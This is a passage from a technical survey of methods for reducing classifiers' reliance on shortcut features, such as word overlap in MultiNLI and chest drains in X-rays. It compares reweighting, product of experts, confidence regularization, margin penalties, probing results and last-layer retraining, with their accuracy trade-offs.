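| Just Train Twice | 71.7 / 71.7 | 75.2 / 53.3 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| Squared-logit penalty | 80.5 / 78.7 | 81.4 / 70.3 | 69.9 / 67.8 |
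| σ-damp | 78.6 / 74.8 | 79.4 / 70.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| σ-stitch | 75.9 / 74.5 | 81.1 / 76.7 | 67.8 / 66.0 |
| Log penalty | 78.2 / 77.9 | 82.8 / 74.2 | 68.4 / 66.8 |

The results don't include average accuracies, so the effect on ordinary accuracy is unknown. Margin control's advantage is also doubtful when group labels are available for tuning. Class balancing, as tested by Idrissi and colleagues, did better on Waterbirds, about equally well on CelebA and only slightly worse on CivilComments. Margin control also used separate settings for each class in this comparison.

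Without group labels, Just Train Twice did worse than standard training on two of the three datasets, while every margin-control loss did much better than standard training. Margin control was also less sensitive to learning rate and weight decay. On CelebA, standard training exceeded 60% worst-group accuracy with only two of eight combinations of these settings, while every margin-control loss exceeded 70% with all eight. Puli and colleagues suspect that a large learning rate and strong weight decay limit the margins as a side effect, which would explain why the standard baseline varies so much between papers.

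*Elastic Representation* (2025) limits the learned features instead of the output by penalizing their size, including their nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values of the feature matrix). On Waterbirds and CelebA, it achieved significantly higher worst-group accuracy than weight decay, with little loss of average accuracy. On CelebA, strengthening the penalty raised accuracy for blond people until it exceeded the average, so the penalty's strength controls the balance between groups, and someone still has to choose it.

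### Where a score still helps

A general limit removes the benefit of treating shortcut examples differently, which only helps if the network has another way to fit them. In the example of 100 pairs with a negation word, a network that receives only that word has no other way. Label smoothing at $\epsilon = 0.1$ lowers its probability for contradiction only from 0.90 to 0.84, because a general limit leaves the statistics of the training data almost unchanged. Confidence regularization lowers it to 0.39 because its score alters those statistics.

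So a general limit should be enough for tasks like Waterbirds, where the network can easily recognize the intended feature and that feature determines the label. Natural language inference is harder in both respects, and the scores do seem to matter there, judging by the focal-loss results and the shuffled scores on MNLI-hard. Neither the squared-logit penalty nor the other margin-control losses were tested in these two papers on HANS or MultiNLI, where a comparison with score-based softening would be most informative.

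*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses a simple model to explain why early scores work. If the shortcut's signal is stronger than the intended one, the loss on shortcut examples falls from the first step, while the loss on counter-shortcut examples first rises above its starting value of $\log 2$. Both losses later approach zero, so most methods look for the difference early. However, recent work suggests that scores don't have to come from early training.

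*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) finds the counter-shortcut examples after training, using two forward passes per example and no group labels. Rebalancing the training data with these examples raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% with true group labels. The squared-logit penalty reached 80.5% on the same benchmark without identifying any of them, but it started from a much stronger baseline.

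## What happens to in-distribution accuracy, and why

The methods described so far differ widely in how they affect accuracy on ordinary data. Confidence regularization slightly improved BERT's accuracy on FEVER, product of experts lowered accuracy on MultiNLI by up to four points, and every method lowered accuracy on Quora questions.

Suppression can lower in-distribution accuracy for two reasons. A shortcut often carries real information about in-distribution data, which a model loses when it stops using the shortcut. Suppression can also leave the model with too little training signal to learn the task well. Better training can fix the second problem but not the first, because a model cannot benefit from information it ignores.

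### What the shortcut is worth

Suppose a task has two equally common labels. A shortcut points to the right label in 90% of ordinary examples, and a task feature, which keeps working when the shortcut fails, points to it in 80%. The two make their errors independently. When they disagree, the shortcut is right more often, so the most accurate rule on ordinary data always follows the shortcut and scores 90%. A model that ignores the shortcut scores 80%. If the task feature is right 95% of the time instead, the most accurate rule follows the task feature, and ignoring the shortcut does not reduce accuracy.

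| Task feature is right | Best rule for ordinary data | Same rule, shortcut reversed | Task feature alone, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 10% | 80% |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Standard training would produce a model that uses the shortcut in both cases, because it minimises cross-entropy rather than the number of errors. With only the task feature, which is 95% accurate, the lowest average loss a model can reach is 0.199. A model that also uses the shortcut can be 99.4% confident when the two features agree and 68% confident when they disagree. This lowers the loss to 0.119 without changing any of the model's answers.

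Real evidence also comes in degrees. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) analyses a model in which both features are numbers with normally distributed noise of variance 1. The shortcut averages $+\mu_s$ for one label and $-\mu_s$ for the other, and the task feature averages $\pm\mu_c$. The best linear classifier for ordinary data weights the two features in proportion to $\mu_s$ and $\mu_c$, so it always uses both. If the shortcut's weight is multiplied by a factor $k$, the accuracy becomes

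$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_c^2 \pm k\,\mu_s^2}{\sqrt{\mu_c^2 + k^2\mu_s^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The plus sign applies to ordinary data and the minus sign to data with the shortcut reversed. Suppose again that the shortcut alone would be right 90% of the time and the task feature alone 80%:

| Weight on the shortcut, relative to the best | Ordinary data | Shortcut reversed |
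|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.7% | 27.1% |
| 50% | 92.6% | 45.8% |
| 25% | 89.3% | 63.0% |
| 0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Halving the shortcut's weight lowers ordinary accuracy by about one point and raises accuracy on reversed data by 19 points. Removing the other half lowers ordinary accuracy by nearly 13 points. The first cuts have little effect on ordinary accuracy because it hardly changes near its maximum. A small drop therefore doesn't show that the shortcut contributed little, since the model may still be using much of it. Even when the task feature is right 95% of the time, ignoring the shortcut in this model lowers accuracy from 98.1% to 95.0%, because the shortcut helps to decide borderline cases.

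The drop in accuracy across a whole dataset also depends on how often the cue occurs. If a tenth of the examples contain it, a drop of 10 points on those examples lowers the average by one point.

For MultiNLI, Utama and colleagues traced most of the accuracy lost by product of experts to the examples that the bias-only model gets right. When they added the bias-only model's predictions back at test time, ordinary accuracy rose to the level of standard BERT, and accuracy on HANS fell to standard BERT's poor level. This is consistent with the lost accuracy having come from the shortcut, but it doesn't prove it. Because the bias-only model is right on exactly those examples, adding its predictions back would also hide any failure to learn them properly.

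Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for the same conflict in real data. In one dataset, Camelyon17, the task is to detect tumours in tissue images, and the out-of-distribution images come from a different hospital. They retrained only the last layer of each of ten pretrained networks, for one to ten epochs and with ten random seeds. For nearly every network, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy moved in opposite directions as the number of epochs changed. The pattern became much clearer when they also trained sets of classifiers to rely on different features. They found inverse patterns to varying extents in four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds.

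Earlier large studies had reported that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rise together or show no clear relation. Teney and colleagues reproduced one such result with their own models by keeping only those trained for ten epochs and plotting all ten networks together, which hid the inverse pattern. Their finding also affects model selection, because researchers who keep the training epoch with the best in-distribution accuracy will miss the most robust model whenever the two accuracies conflict.

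### How much training data is left

A training set in which half the examples hardly count is in some sense smaller than it looks. The usual measure is the effective sample size. If example $i$ has weight $w_i$, it is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

*FOSSIL* (2025) uses $N_{\text{eff}}$ for weighted training data and traces the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (2026) calls the same quantity the effective data size. The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average. If $n$ independent losses each have variance $\sigma^2$, their weighted average has variance $\sigma^2/N_{\text{eff}}$, the same as an unweighted average of $N_{\text{eff}}$ losses. With equal weights, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is $n$.

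On Quora questions, the word-overlap model that Utama and colleagues used gave 53% of the training examples a shortcut degree above 0.8. Suppose these examples have a weight of 0.1 and the other 47% a weight of 0.8. Per training example, the weights add up to 0.429 and their squares to 0.306, so

$$\frac{N_{\text{eff}}}{n} = \frac{0.429^2}{0.306} \approx 0.60$$

and about 60% of the data are left. On MultiNLI, where only 12% of the examples have such a high shortcut degree, the same two weights would leave about 91%.

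The 60% figure is a rough guide. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) shows that the effective sample size formula depends on so many assumptions that it may not be a reasonable approximation in importance sampling, a method for estimating averages from weighted random draws. In training, the assumption of equal variances is doubtful because a model's losses on easy examples tend to be small and similar.

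The formula also doesn't account for which examples lose weight. Quora has about 362,000 training pairs, so losing a random 40% would leave about 217,000 and probably lower BERT's accuracy only slightly. But suppression mostly removes one kind of example. When He and colleagues deleted the MultiNLI examples that could be solved using overlap features, accuracy fell to 51.7%. When Du and colleagues softened random MultiNLI examples, accuracy was 84.2%. These were different interventions, but together they suggest that which examples lose weight matters more than the effective number.

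When training data is scarce, a shortcut can be useful even if it adds no information beyond the task features. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show this with a linear model. The target is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$, and the shortcut is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Training finds the smallest coefficients that fit this example.

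Without the shortcut, those coefficients are 2 for $z_1$ and 0 for $z_2$. With it, they are 1 for $z_1$ and 1 for $s$, since $1^2 + 1^2$ is smaller than $2^2$. But $s$ contains $\alpha z_2$, so the model in effect gives $z_2$ a coefficient of $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4, this coefficient is closer than 0 to the true value of 2, so removing the shortcut makes predictions worse. Removing it makes no difference if $\alpha$ is exactly 0 or 4, and improves predictions for all other values.

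Khani and Liang also trained networks to detect lipstick in CelebA photographs, where the shortcut was earrings, and toxicity in comments, where it was identity terms. Removing the shortcut lowered average accuracy, though some groups gained as much as 30% while others lost 7%. They then used unlabelled examples and a technique called robust self-training to bring average accuracy back to about the level of the full model, still without the shortcut. More data can help in this situation, but no amount would recover the 10 points lost in the two-label example.

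### Quora questions, where every method lost accuracy

Utama and colleagues trained BERT on Quora Question Pairs with a bias-only model that sees only how the words of the two questions overlap. They tested it on ordinary Quora pairs and on PAWS, whose pairs share nearly all their words. These are the average accuracies over five runs:

| Method | Quora: duplicates | Quora: not duplicates | PAWS: duplicates | PAWS: not duplicates |
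|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 88.4 | 92.5 | 96.9 | 9.8 |
| Learned-mixin | 77.5 | 91.9 | 69.7 | 51.7 |
| Product of experts | 80.8 | 93.5 | 71.0 | 49.9 |
| Confidence regularization | 85.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 19.8 |

Confidence regularization kept its accuracy on MultiNLI and FEVER, but here it lost 3.4 points on ordinary duplicates. Its accuracy on PAWS pairs that aren't duplicates rose only from 9.8% to 19.8%. Product of experts gained four times as much on those pairs but lost more than twice as much on ordinary duplicates.

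This difference between the two methods mostly disappears in overall accuracy. About 37% of Quora pairs are duplicates, so overall accuracy is roughly 91.0% for standard training, 89.1% for confidence regularization and 88.8% for product of experts.

The PAWS gains are also smaller than they look. A model that guesses at random averages 50% over the two kinds of PAWS pair, however often it answers "duplicate". Standard training averages 53.4%, confidence regularization 55.4% and product of experts 60.5%. Most of the jump from 9.8% to 49.9% therefore comes from answering "duplicate" less often, and only a modest part from telling the two kinds apart.

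Utama and colleagues blame the loss of accuracy on how common shortcuts are in the data. Overlap features alone are enough to classify almost 80% of the Quora training examples correctly, and 53% of the examples have a shortcut degree above 0.8. If the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 0.96, the softened target is 0.65 at a shortcut degree of 0.8 and 0.58 at 0.9. More than half the training set then has targets between 0.5 and about 0.65, which may be too weak a signal for learning the task.

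A general shortage of training signal should lower accuracy on both labels, as happened with confidence regularization. It explains the result for product of experts less well, because that method lost accuracy only on duplicates and improved by a point on the rest. That loss probably comes from relying less on the shortcut. Shared words are good evidence for "duplicate" on ordinary Quora data, so a model that gives them less weight will miss some duplicates.

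Restoring the suppressed examples during training doesn't separate the two causes. In follow-up work, Utama and colleagues also tested gradually easing suppression on Quora with example weights, trying six final strengths from full suppression to none. The more weight the shortcut examples regained, the further scores on PAWS fell, and with no suppression left at the end, they returned to the level of standard training. Even late in training, BERT could still learn the shortcut from these examples, which are also the ones that could restore ordinary accuracy.

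Adding counter-shortcut examples worked better. Utama and colleagues added 2,500 PAWS pairs to the Quora training data, enlarging it by less than 1%, and tested on the remaining 10,000 or so PAWS pairs. With all 2,500 included, BERT's accuracy was 71.63% with standard training and 77.05% with confidence regularization. Product of experts overcorrected, reaching 93% accuracy on non-duplicate pairs while its accuracy on duplicates fell by up to 40%.

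If 31% of this test set are duplicates, as is usual, always answering "not duplicate" would score about 69%. Standard training was then barely better than that, and confidence regularization about 8 points better. Softening seems to need some examples on which the shortcut fails, because the model can learn what to use instead only from those.

### Correcting a model after training

An experiment with chest X-rays isolates the accuracy lost by giving up the shortcut's information, because it changes a model's outputs without retraining the model. The task is to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest drain, so a drain on the X-ray is a strong clue to the diagnosis but useless for finding patients who haven't been treated yet.

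Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, argue that a model calibrated to such data must be overconfident in one of the two groups. In their training data, 75% of the pneumothorax cases have a drain and 75% of the other cases don't. If both kinds of case are equally common, 75% of patients with a drain and 25% of those without one are ill, so a model whose probabilities are accurate in each group must give them average probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. In data where half of each group is ill, those averages are 25 percentage points too high for patients with a drain and 25 too low for the others.

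The remedy is to convert each group's probabilities to a common prevalence $\pi^*$. If a share $\pi_g$ of group $g$ is ill in the training data, a probability $r$ becomes a new probability $r'$ with the odds

$$\frac{r'}{1-r'} = \frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{1-\pi_g}{\pi_g}\cdot\frac{\pi^*}{1-\pi^*}$$

With $\pi^* = 0.5$, a probability of 0.90 for a patient with a drain becomes 0.75, and so does a probability of 0.50 for a patient without one. The two images were otherwise equally suspicious, and the drain accounted for the difference between the original probabilities. The formula subtracts 1.10 from the logit for patients with a drain and adds 1.10 for patients without one. This removes the shortcut's contribution after training, whereas product of experts accounts for it during training. In practice, Kina and Petersen fit a separate calibration curve for each group on validation data, with both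 labels weighted equally.

The measure of success is AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is chance. It is computed separately for aligned cases, where the ill patients have drains and the healthy ones don't, and for misaligned cases, where the reverse is true. On the CheXpert dataset, an ordinary image network scored 0.995 on aligned cases and 0.23 on misaligned ones. After recalibration, it scored 0.73 on both.

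Every training example kept its full weight, so the fall in AUROC from 0.995 to 0.73 can't come from lost training signal. In the aligned cases, the drain alone separates ill from healthy perfectly, and this network reaches only 0.73 using the rest of the image. Because the test set has only 100 images, each AUROC has a sampling error of roughly 0.07. That is too large to rank methods with similar scores, but small compared with the change from 0.23 to 0.73.

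Two large pretrained image models had more features to use besides the drain. With MedSigLIP, recalibration lowered AUROC from 0.89 to 0.76 on aligned cases and raised it from 0.57 to 0.87 on misaligned ones. The corrected model does better where the drain is misleading than where it is helpful, which suggests that the correction was too strong.

The method requires knowing at test time whether each patient has a drain. Kina and Petersen had to train a second network to label the drains in CheXpert, and kept only the images on which it was most confident.

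### How far to suppress a shortcut that is partly valid

Some shortcuts are also valid evidence. People who speak a language well tend to say more in a speaking test, so the length of an answer is a reasonable clue to ability, but a test-taker can exploit it by talking for longer. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (Gao, Gales and Knill, 2026) studies programs that score learners' spoken English. It cites an earlier study of written essays, in which the best way to fool an automatic scorer was to repeat the same paragraphs 37 times.

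Their measure is Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$, which is 1 when the answers have the same order on two quantities and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The number of words had a correlation of 0.66 with human scores and 0.87 with the scores of ModernBERT, a fine-tuned text model. Speaking time had a correlation of 0.45 with human scores and 0.71 with the scores of wav2vec 2.0, a fine-tuned audio model.

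Gao and colleagues then trained the models with the loss

$$L = -\rho(\hat y, y) + \lambda\,\rho(\hat y, z)$$

where $\hat y$ is the model's score, $y$ the human score and $z$ the length of the answer. (They use a smooth approximation of the ranks, since ranks have no useful gradient.) The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly training discourages reliance on length.

At $\lambda \approx 0.13$ for text and 0.17 for audio, the models relied on length as much as the human examiners did. The text model lost little accuracy at this setting, and the audio model lost a moderate amount. With a larger $\lambda$, agreement with the human scores dropped more steeply. Gao and colleagues propose a larger $\lambda$ for tests where cheating is the main worry, and accept the lower agreement. Correlation with the speech recogniser's average confidence, a measure unrelated to the shortcut, barely changed until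 $\lambda$ was high, so the penalty didn't simply make the models worse at everything.

The two settings resemble the two parts of the weight in the earlier table. Removing the excess lowers accuracy only slightly, while accuracy drops a lot when the valid part is removed. A result from another model also suggests that the excess added little. Without any fine-tuning, the language model Qwen2.5-72B agreed with the human scores almost as well as ModernBERT did (0.755 compared with 0.761), although its correlation with word count was only 0.73.

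The human correlation is a sensible target when length is evidence of ability in every test the program will mark, but it is wrong for a cue like the chest drain, which has no value for untreated patients.

### What "preserved accuracy" should mean

Average accuracy can stay the same while some people gain and others lose. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) measured how large these differences can be in *Reweighting is not Harmless*. They simulated 3,000 datasets in which 20% of people belonged to a group with an illness rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for everyone else. They weighted the examples so that group membership no longer predicted illness, which gave ill members of the smaller group a weight of about 0.79.

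The share of ill people in that group whom a logistic regression missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, both for this model and for five other kinds of classifier. The labels in these simulations were correct, so group membership was real evidence about who was ill. If doctors had overlooked many cases in the other group, the same shift might have corrected an error.

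The natural subgroups for a shortcut are the examples where it helps, those where it misleads, and those without the cue, each split by label if there are enough examples. On Quora, splitting by label alone showed that product of experts had lost 7.6 points on duplicates.

The number of training runs matters too. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, point out that failing to find a significant difference between two methods is no evidence that they are equal, especially with two or three runs each. They recommend an equivalence test. Researchers choose a tolerance $\delta$ before the experiment, and may call two methods equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. If the methods really are equal and the standard deviation between runs is $\tau$,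 an 80% chance of passing takes about

$$n \approx 17\left(\frac{\tau}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs per method. Knopov and Shvai advise at least five runs in any case, because the formula is unreliable below that. Their own earlier comparison of two image models had two runs per method, and they estimate that it had only about a 3% chance of passing.

The variation between runs depends heavily on the task. Across 25 separately pretrained copies of BERT, the standard deviation was 0.2 points on MultiNLI, 0.5 on a movie-review task and 6.1 on RTE, a small inference dataset with 277 test pairs. With a tolerance of one point, five runs per method are enough for the first two tasks, but RTE would need 636.

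By this standard, confidence regularization preserves average accuracy on MultiNLI. In Utama and colleagues' five runs, its average accuracy equals that of standard training, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points for confidence regularization and 0.3 for standard training. The 90% interval for the difference is about 0.3 points either way, which passes with a tolerance of half a point but not a quarter of a point. For a claim of no loss, only the lower end of the interval matters, because a gain would not contradict the claim.

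Even when careful tests find no loss in ordinary accuracy, a method may not have done anything useful. Ravuru and Srivastava applied eight methods to movie reviews, targeting eight features that predict the label but that BERT, according to their editing test, didn't rely on as shortcuts. Seven stayed within half a point of standard training's 92.1% on ordinary reviews and brought no consistent gain on other review and tweet datasets. The eighth, LEACE, erases from the model's internal representation everything a linear classifier could use to detect the targeted features. It reduced ordinary accuracy to 72.2%, because those features overlapped with the sentiment the model was supposed to detect. These were single runs, so differences of half a point mean little, but a 20-point loss is far too large to be due to chance.

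## Whether the trained model still uses the shortcut

A higher score on HANS or FEVER-Symmetric shows that a model's answers have changed, but not what happened inside the model. Three claims are easy to confuse: that the model's answers depend less on the shortcut, that its representation (the list of numbers BERT passes to its final classification layer) no longer contains the shortcut, and that the model has learned the task feature, such as whether two sentences really conflict.

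Suppose the representation consists of two numbers, one for negation and one for conflict. If the final layer gives the negation number a weight of 0, the answers don't depend on negation, even though the representation still contains it. The answers also couldn't depend on negation if the representation lacked that number, but it might lack the number for conflict too, leaving the model's answers no better than chance.

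Changing the cue in the input directly tests whether the model's answers depend on it. LTGR did only moderately well on such a test, because the planted quotation mark still misled it on most contradictions. Testing the other two claims requires examining the model's representation.

### Looking for the shortcut with a probe

In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Michael Mendelson and Yonatan Belinkov removed the final layer from fine-tuned BERT models and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the representations. The probe predicts whether a sentence pair has a particular surface property, rather than whether it is an entailment or a contradiction. The property might be that all the hypothesis words occur in the premise, or that the hypothesis contains one of 27 negative words such as "never". Half the pairs have the property, so guessing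 gives 50% accuracy.

Accuracy doesn't show how easily the probe finds the property, because a probe with plenty of training examples can be accurate even when the signal is weak. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also measured description length. This is the number of bits needed to send someone all the correct answers, when the receiver already has the representations and both sides keep retraining the same probe on the answers sent so far. The sooner the probe predicts well, the fewer bits are needed.

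Without a probe, each yes-or-no answer takes one bit to encode. Compression is the number of bits without the probe divided by the number with it, so a compression of 3.2 means 0.31 bits per answer and 4.9 means 0.20. The table shows some results for word overlap on MultiNLI, averaged over five runs. The last column is accuracy on the HANS items where the words overlap but the premise doesn't entail the hypothesis.

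| Model | Compression | Probe accuracy | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 1.4 | 59.7 | – |
| BERT before fine-tuning | 1.9 | 77.4 | – |
| Standard training | 3.2 | 88.8 | 38.9 |
| Product of experts, overlap features | 4.0 | 91.7 | 65.3 |
| Confidence regularization, shallow model | 4.6 | 92.3 | 53.2 |
| Debiased focal loss, TinyBERT | 4.8 | 93.6 | 75.3 |
| Debiased focal loss, TinyBERT trained alongside | 4.9 | 93.0 | 74.0 |

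Ordinary fine-tuning makes overlap easier to detect, and suppression makes it easier still. All eight suppressed models had higher compression than the standard one, including the two whose accuracy on these HANS items was nearly double the standard model's. Mendelson and Belinkov also strengthened debiased focal loss by raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 4, and compression rose with it. This is stronger evidence than comparing methods, because only the amount of suppression changed.

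Mendelson and Belinkov found the same trends when they probed the examples of each label separately, which suggests that the probe was not just detecting the label. They needed this check because about nine in ten of the overlapping MultiNLI pairs that McCoy and colleagues counted are entailments, so a representation that encoded only the correct label would already be a good clue to overlap.

There is weaker support for the broader claim that methods which make a model more robust also make the shortcut easier to detect. Across three datasets and three properties, six of the seven correlations between robustness and compression were positive, ranging from 0.29 to 0.76. The seventh, for negation on MultiNLI, was −0.26. Each correlation is based on only six to eight models, and none is statistically significant at the 5% level. There are also clear exceptions. On SNLI, confidence regularization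 lowered compression for overlap from 4.6 to 4.2, while accuracy on the HANS items rose from 48.4% to 62.0%. On FEVER, compression for negative words rose only from 2.97 to between 3.00 and 3.31.

### Why the shortcut might become easier to detect

A model may have to represent a cue to discount it. To get pair C ("The man is not asleep") right, it must detect "not" and determine what the word negates. A representation without "not" would make the pair harder. The same may be true of overlap, since a model must match up the words in two sentences before it can compare their order. Mendelson and Belinkov say that a more detectable shortcut is not necessarily bad.

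*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* offers some indirect support. Whitening rescales a representation to make all its directions vary equally, which removes a linear classifier's preference for the features that vary most. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. The paper suggests the results may differ because a model needs the negation words to recognize entailment but doesn't need the background to recognize a bird.

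The less favorable reading is that suppression changes only the final decision and the model still recognizes the shortcut. Softened targets even reward this, since a student can match them by lowering its confidence whenever it recognizes the shortcut. This would explain why the shortcut becomes easier to detect even when the method improves HANS accuracy only modestly.

A probe can't distinguish between these interpretations, because it shows only that the representation contains the information, not whether the final layer uses it or for what purpose.

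### Changing the representation directly

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* that reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularization only adjust the probability of a label given the shortcut, and that this is why these methods lose ordinary accuracy. Their method, debiasing contrastive learning (DCT), is designed to change the representation itself.

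Contrastive learning pulls the representations of some examples together and pushes others apart. For an example with representation $h_i$, a set $P$ of examples to pull closer and a set $N$ to push away, the loss is roughly

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{j \in P} \log \frac{e^{h_i \cdot h_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k \in N} e^{h_i \cdot h_k/\tau}}$$

where a small $\tau$, here 0.04, makes the loss more sensitive to differences in similarity. This loss makes up a tenth of the total and ordinary cross-entropy the rest.

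DCT's effect depends on which examples it pulls closer to the current one and which it pushes away. To choose the examples to pull closer, it collects training examples that a TinyBERT bias-only model gets wrong with a confidence of at least 0.6. From those with the same label as the current example, it takes the 150 least similar to it. It pushes away the example with a different label that is most similar to the current one in the bias-only model's representation. For pair A, the examples to pull closer could include a contradiction with no negation, which TinyBERT mistook for an entailment because of shared words. The example to push away could be pair C, which also contains "not" but has another label. If the representation of pair A consisted mostly of "not", it would be too far from that contradiction and too close to pair C.

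Lyu and colleagues used the same bias-only model for every method on MultiNLI:

| Training | Overlap: compression | Overlap: probe accuracy | Negation: compression | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.29 | 88.8 | 2.44 | 84.2 | 61.2 |
| Reweighting | 3.68 | 90.4 | 2.53 | 82.6 | 66.2 |
| Product of experts | 3.68 | 92.4 | 2.47 | 81.6 | 67.3 |
| Confidence regularization | 4.34 | 93.3 | 2.70 | 84.2 | 64.9 |
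| DCT | 2.79 | 85.4 | 1.88 | 84.2 | 68.3 |

DCT made both shortcuts harder to detect than in the standard model, without losing accuracy on MultiNLI. On FEVER, it kept ordinary accuracy, at 87.1%, and raised accuracy on version 2 of FEVER-Symmetric from 63.8% to 68.5%. So a model can become more robust without its shortcuts becoming easier to detect.

DCT didn't remove the shortcuts. The probe still detected overlap 85% of the time, and the compression of 2.79 is well above the 1.9 that Mendelson and Belinkov measured before fine-tuning. DCT beat product of experts on HANS by only one point, which is about as large as the variation between runs. Removing both rules for choosing examples lowered HANS accuracy to 63.2%, so the choice of examples accounts for about 5 of the 7 points gained. Of the five confidence thresholds that Lyu and colleagues tried, 0.6 gave the best HANS score, which may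 make the result slightly too high.

The table also counts against their explanation of lost accuracy. Overlap was easiest to detect after confidence regularization, yet that method lost no accuracy on MultiNLI. Product of experts raised compression much less but lost 2.6 points. How easily a probe detects the shortcut therefore does not predict ordinary accuracy or accuracy on HANS very well.

### Task features in ordinary models

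If a standard model already represents the task feature, a robust method may only need to make the model use it. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested this by training an image network on Waterbirds in the standard way. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the original images and 93.7% when the birds were shown on a plain grey background. For a network trained only on images where the background matched the bird, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. This second network had learned to recognize birds without seeing any counter-shortcut examples, but it gave the background too much weight.

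Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, discards the final layer and trains a new one on a small held-out set in which all groups are the same size. The rest of the network stays fixed. They fit the new layer ten times on different balanced samples and average the results. The table shows worst-group / average accuracy:

| Test set | Standard training | New final layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
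| Waterbirds | 74.9 / 98.1 | 92.9 / 94.2 | 91.4 / 93.5 |
| CelebA | 46.9 / 95.3 | 88.3 / 91.3 | 88.9 / 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 / 82.8 | 74.7 / 82.1 | 77.7 / 81.4 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 / 92.1 | 70.1 / 87.2 | 69.9 / 88.9 |

Replacing one layer does about as well as training the whole network with group DRO, except on MultiNLI. Average accuracy also drops by a similar amount, which makes sense if the drop comes from giving up a useful shortcut.

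Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, asked whether robust training improves the representation. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with standard training and 90.6% with group DRO. After both networks got a new final layer, the scores were 91.1% and 90%. With new final layers, no robust method beat standard training by more than one or two points on any of the six datasets, which included MultiNLI. A new final layer also didn't improve the best group DRO models, except on a satellite-image task where the held-out images were also more recent. Group DRO seems to work mainly by finding a good final layer.

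But Waterbirds is an easy case. An image network that had never been trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% with only a new final layer, because it had already learned to recognize birds from the ImageNet photo collection. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried images made of two stacked pictures, with a handwritten 0 or 1 as the shortcut and a harder picture as the task. Even when the shortcut matched the label in every training image, a new final layer could recover the task if the harder picture was a digit or a piece of clothing. It did much worse if the harder picture was a photograph of a car or truck.

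Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that retraining a model's final layer beat standard training only when the retraining data were better balanced than the original training set. Earlier reports had described a benefit even from held-out data with the same imbalance, but it disappeared when Hill and colleagues controlled the size of the groups. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found on medical data that a new final layer can raise worst-group accuracy but that the model remains susceptible to shortcuts.

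### Less biased networks inside ordinary ones

De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that removing parts of a standard network can also make it more robust. Their method, BISE, keeps all the weights fixed and learns only which neurons or image filters to switch off. It gives more weight to counter-shortcut examples and minimizes

$$J = L_{\text{weighted}} + \gamma\, I(\hat b, b)$$

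The second term measures how much an additional classifier, much like a probe, can tell about the shortcut $b$ from the representation.

BISE was tested on handwritten digits whose background color matched the digit in 99% of the training images. After it removed about a fifth of the network, accuracy on test images with unrelated colors rose from 88.9% to 96.1%. Removing the filters with the smallest weights instead never improved on the original network. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 59.6% to 80.4% when the researchers used validation data to choose the best version, but only to 67.9% when they used the last one.

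On the digits, the weighted loss alone gave 96.0% accuracy. Adding the second term, which makes the shortcut harder to detect, raised accuracy by only 0.1 points, and the second term alone gave 91.1%. Almost all the improvement came from answering counter-shortcut examples correctly rather than from hiding the shortcut.

BISE needs shortcut labels, although De Moura Matos and colleagues also got good results on CelebA with labels guessed from an early model's predictions. BISE has limits similar to those of training a new final layer. On photographs where a type of image corruption matched the label 99% of the time, average accuracy fell from 26.9% to 23.1%, with large differences between runs. With two color shortcuts at once, average accuracy rose only from 58.2% to 60.3%. Choosing what to switch off is also a form of training, so BISE's results show that the existing weights were enough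 to build a robust model but don't prove that the original network already contained one.

### What retraining the whole network adds

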